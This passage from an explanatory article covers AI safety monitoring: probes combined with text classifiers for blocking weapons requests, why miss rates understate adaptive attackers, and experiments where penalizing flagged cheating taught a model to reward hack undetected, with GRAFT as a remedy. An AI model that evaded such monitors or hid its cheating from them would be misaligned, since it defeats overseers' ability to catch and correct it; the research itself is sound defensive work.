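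A reviewer can also use disagreement between levels to decide where to look. If every action seems harmless but the whole run doesn't, the harm may lie in repetition or in how the actions fit together. If one action raises an alarm but the summary looks harmless, the alarm may be false or the summary may have left something out. If only a probe raises an alarm, the text may not show what the model is doing, or the probe may just be reacting to certain words. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports false alarms of this last kind on harmless text.

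### Probes combined with text classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic combines activations and text to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads every layer of the protected model. The system smooths the probe's score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger an alarm.

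Roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded attempts to get past the safeguards succeeded against the all-layer probe when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. Combining the all-layer probe with a text classifier did better than either alone, and better than combining two text classifiers. The probe's and classifier's scores were also less correlated than those of the two classifiers, as one would expect if different levels carry different information.

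In the final system, the probe reads everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a text classifier. The decision then depends on

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

where each z is a score that rises with the estimated chance of harm. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05%. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so 0.05% is close to an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. The table compares the system with three earlier ones that paid testers also attacked. A serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

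| System | Serious failures found | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

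The system clearly saves compute, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found one failure in 198,000 queries, and at the third system's failure rate they would have found only 1.7, so the difference could easily be chance. The system also doesn't require its levels to agree. An exchange that the probe clears never reaches the classifier, and a low probe score can outweigh a high classifier score. The probe adds up evidence from all the layers, as the stacked-input classifier does across resolutions.

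*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports error rates for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a single middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The text monitor in the table is the same model, instructed to classify the prompt.

| Test | Text monitor | Probe averaging the whole prompt | Probe using short windows |
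|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, flagged | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary very long prompts, flagged | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Short harmful requests, missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts, missed | 6.1% | 99.1% | 3.0% |

The length of text over which a single probe averages also matters. In an average over a very long prompt, a short harmful passage hardly changes the score. The better probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so the passage still affects the score, but long prompts cause a few more false alarms.

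The text monitor and the better probe also had different weaknesses. On one set of attacks the probe missed 2.4% and the text monitor 8.7%, while on another the probe missed 42.5% and the text monitor 20.7%. Using the text monitor only when the probe was uncertain, for about 8% of prompts, gave a lower overall error than either alone, though with wide margins of error. But Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

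### Why miss rates don't describe an adversary

Both miss rates in the three-level example, 0.1% and 10%, are averages over a fixed collection of bad runs. Someone who optimizes against all three levels doesn't draw from that collection. The risk from this adversary depends on whether any harmful run gets past every level and how hard it is to find. Even with independent errors and a joint miss rate of 0.1%, a thousand random attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one such run, and a search guided by the monitors' scores could need far fewer attempts. Image detectors based on disagreement also had high detection rates that fell sharply against attacks designed for them.

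Each failed attempt to evade a deployed monitor can get the adversary caught. At a 0.1% miss rate, a thousand attempts would set off about 999 alarms, and the developer could block the user or shut down the agent long before one succeeded. Even monitors with known gaps can therefore provide useful protection if somebody acts on the alarms. This protection is lost in training, where a policy can fail thousands of times and keep learning.

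### When the monitor's verdict becomes part of training

A monitor doesn't change what the model learns if it only flags runs and people decide what to do about them. If the developer instead lowers the reward for flagged runs, the monitor's verdict becomes part of the objective. Training then favours whatever avoids a flag, which includes both good behaviour and misconduct that the monitor misses. Even without this penalty, a developer who trains ten models and releases the one with the fewest flags is selecting for models that avoid them, but choosing among ten models is a much weaker search than thousands of training updates.

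In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which it could also earn the reward by cheating. Their monitor caught every instance of one kind of cheating and none of the others. When they penalized flagged answers, the model stopped the detectable kind, so the monitor no longer flagged any cheating, but it learned to cheat undetected on about 26% of its attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference.

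An alternative called GRAFT uses the monitor to decide which parts of the network learn from each answer. It adds two sets of neurons to the model. Unflagged answers train both sets, while flagged answers train only the second, with double weight. The first set also trains separately on programming problems where cheating isn't possible. After training, the developer deletes the second set.

Before the deletion, the model cheated in the detectable way on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, cheating of all kinds was close to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had at the start. When the researchers trained both sets on every answer and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the drop depended on the routing. The method probably worked because flagged cheating kept its full reward, which left the model little to gain by switching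 to cheating that the monitor couldn't detect.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding runs, half of which contained cheating. They labelled only a fifth of the cheating runs. When they later told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT version never did, while a model trained on data with all the cheating removed cheated about 30% of the time. Without that instruction, most methods led to little cheating, so the experiment gives less evidence about ordinary use. The researchers ran the training only once per method.

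Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which penalties train models to cheat undetected, so their results don't show how common this is in practice. Their reinforcement learning experiments used simple rules as monitors rather than language models. The deletion step in GRAFT can remove useful skills, and the method can fail if the second set of neurons learns only the detectable kind of cheating.

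None of these experiments used a monitor with several levels. If training penalizes what the monitor detects, adding levels should leave less misconduct undetected, but training would still reward whatever remained. Under GRAFT, extra levels would send more misconduct to the neurons that the developer later deletes, without making undetected misconduct more rewarding than detected misconduct.
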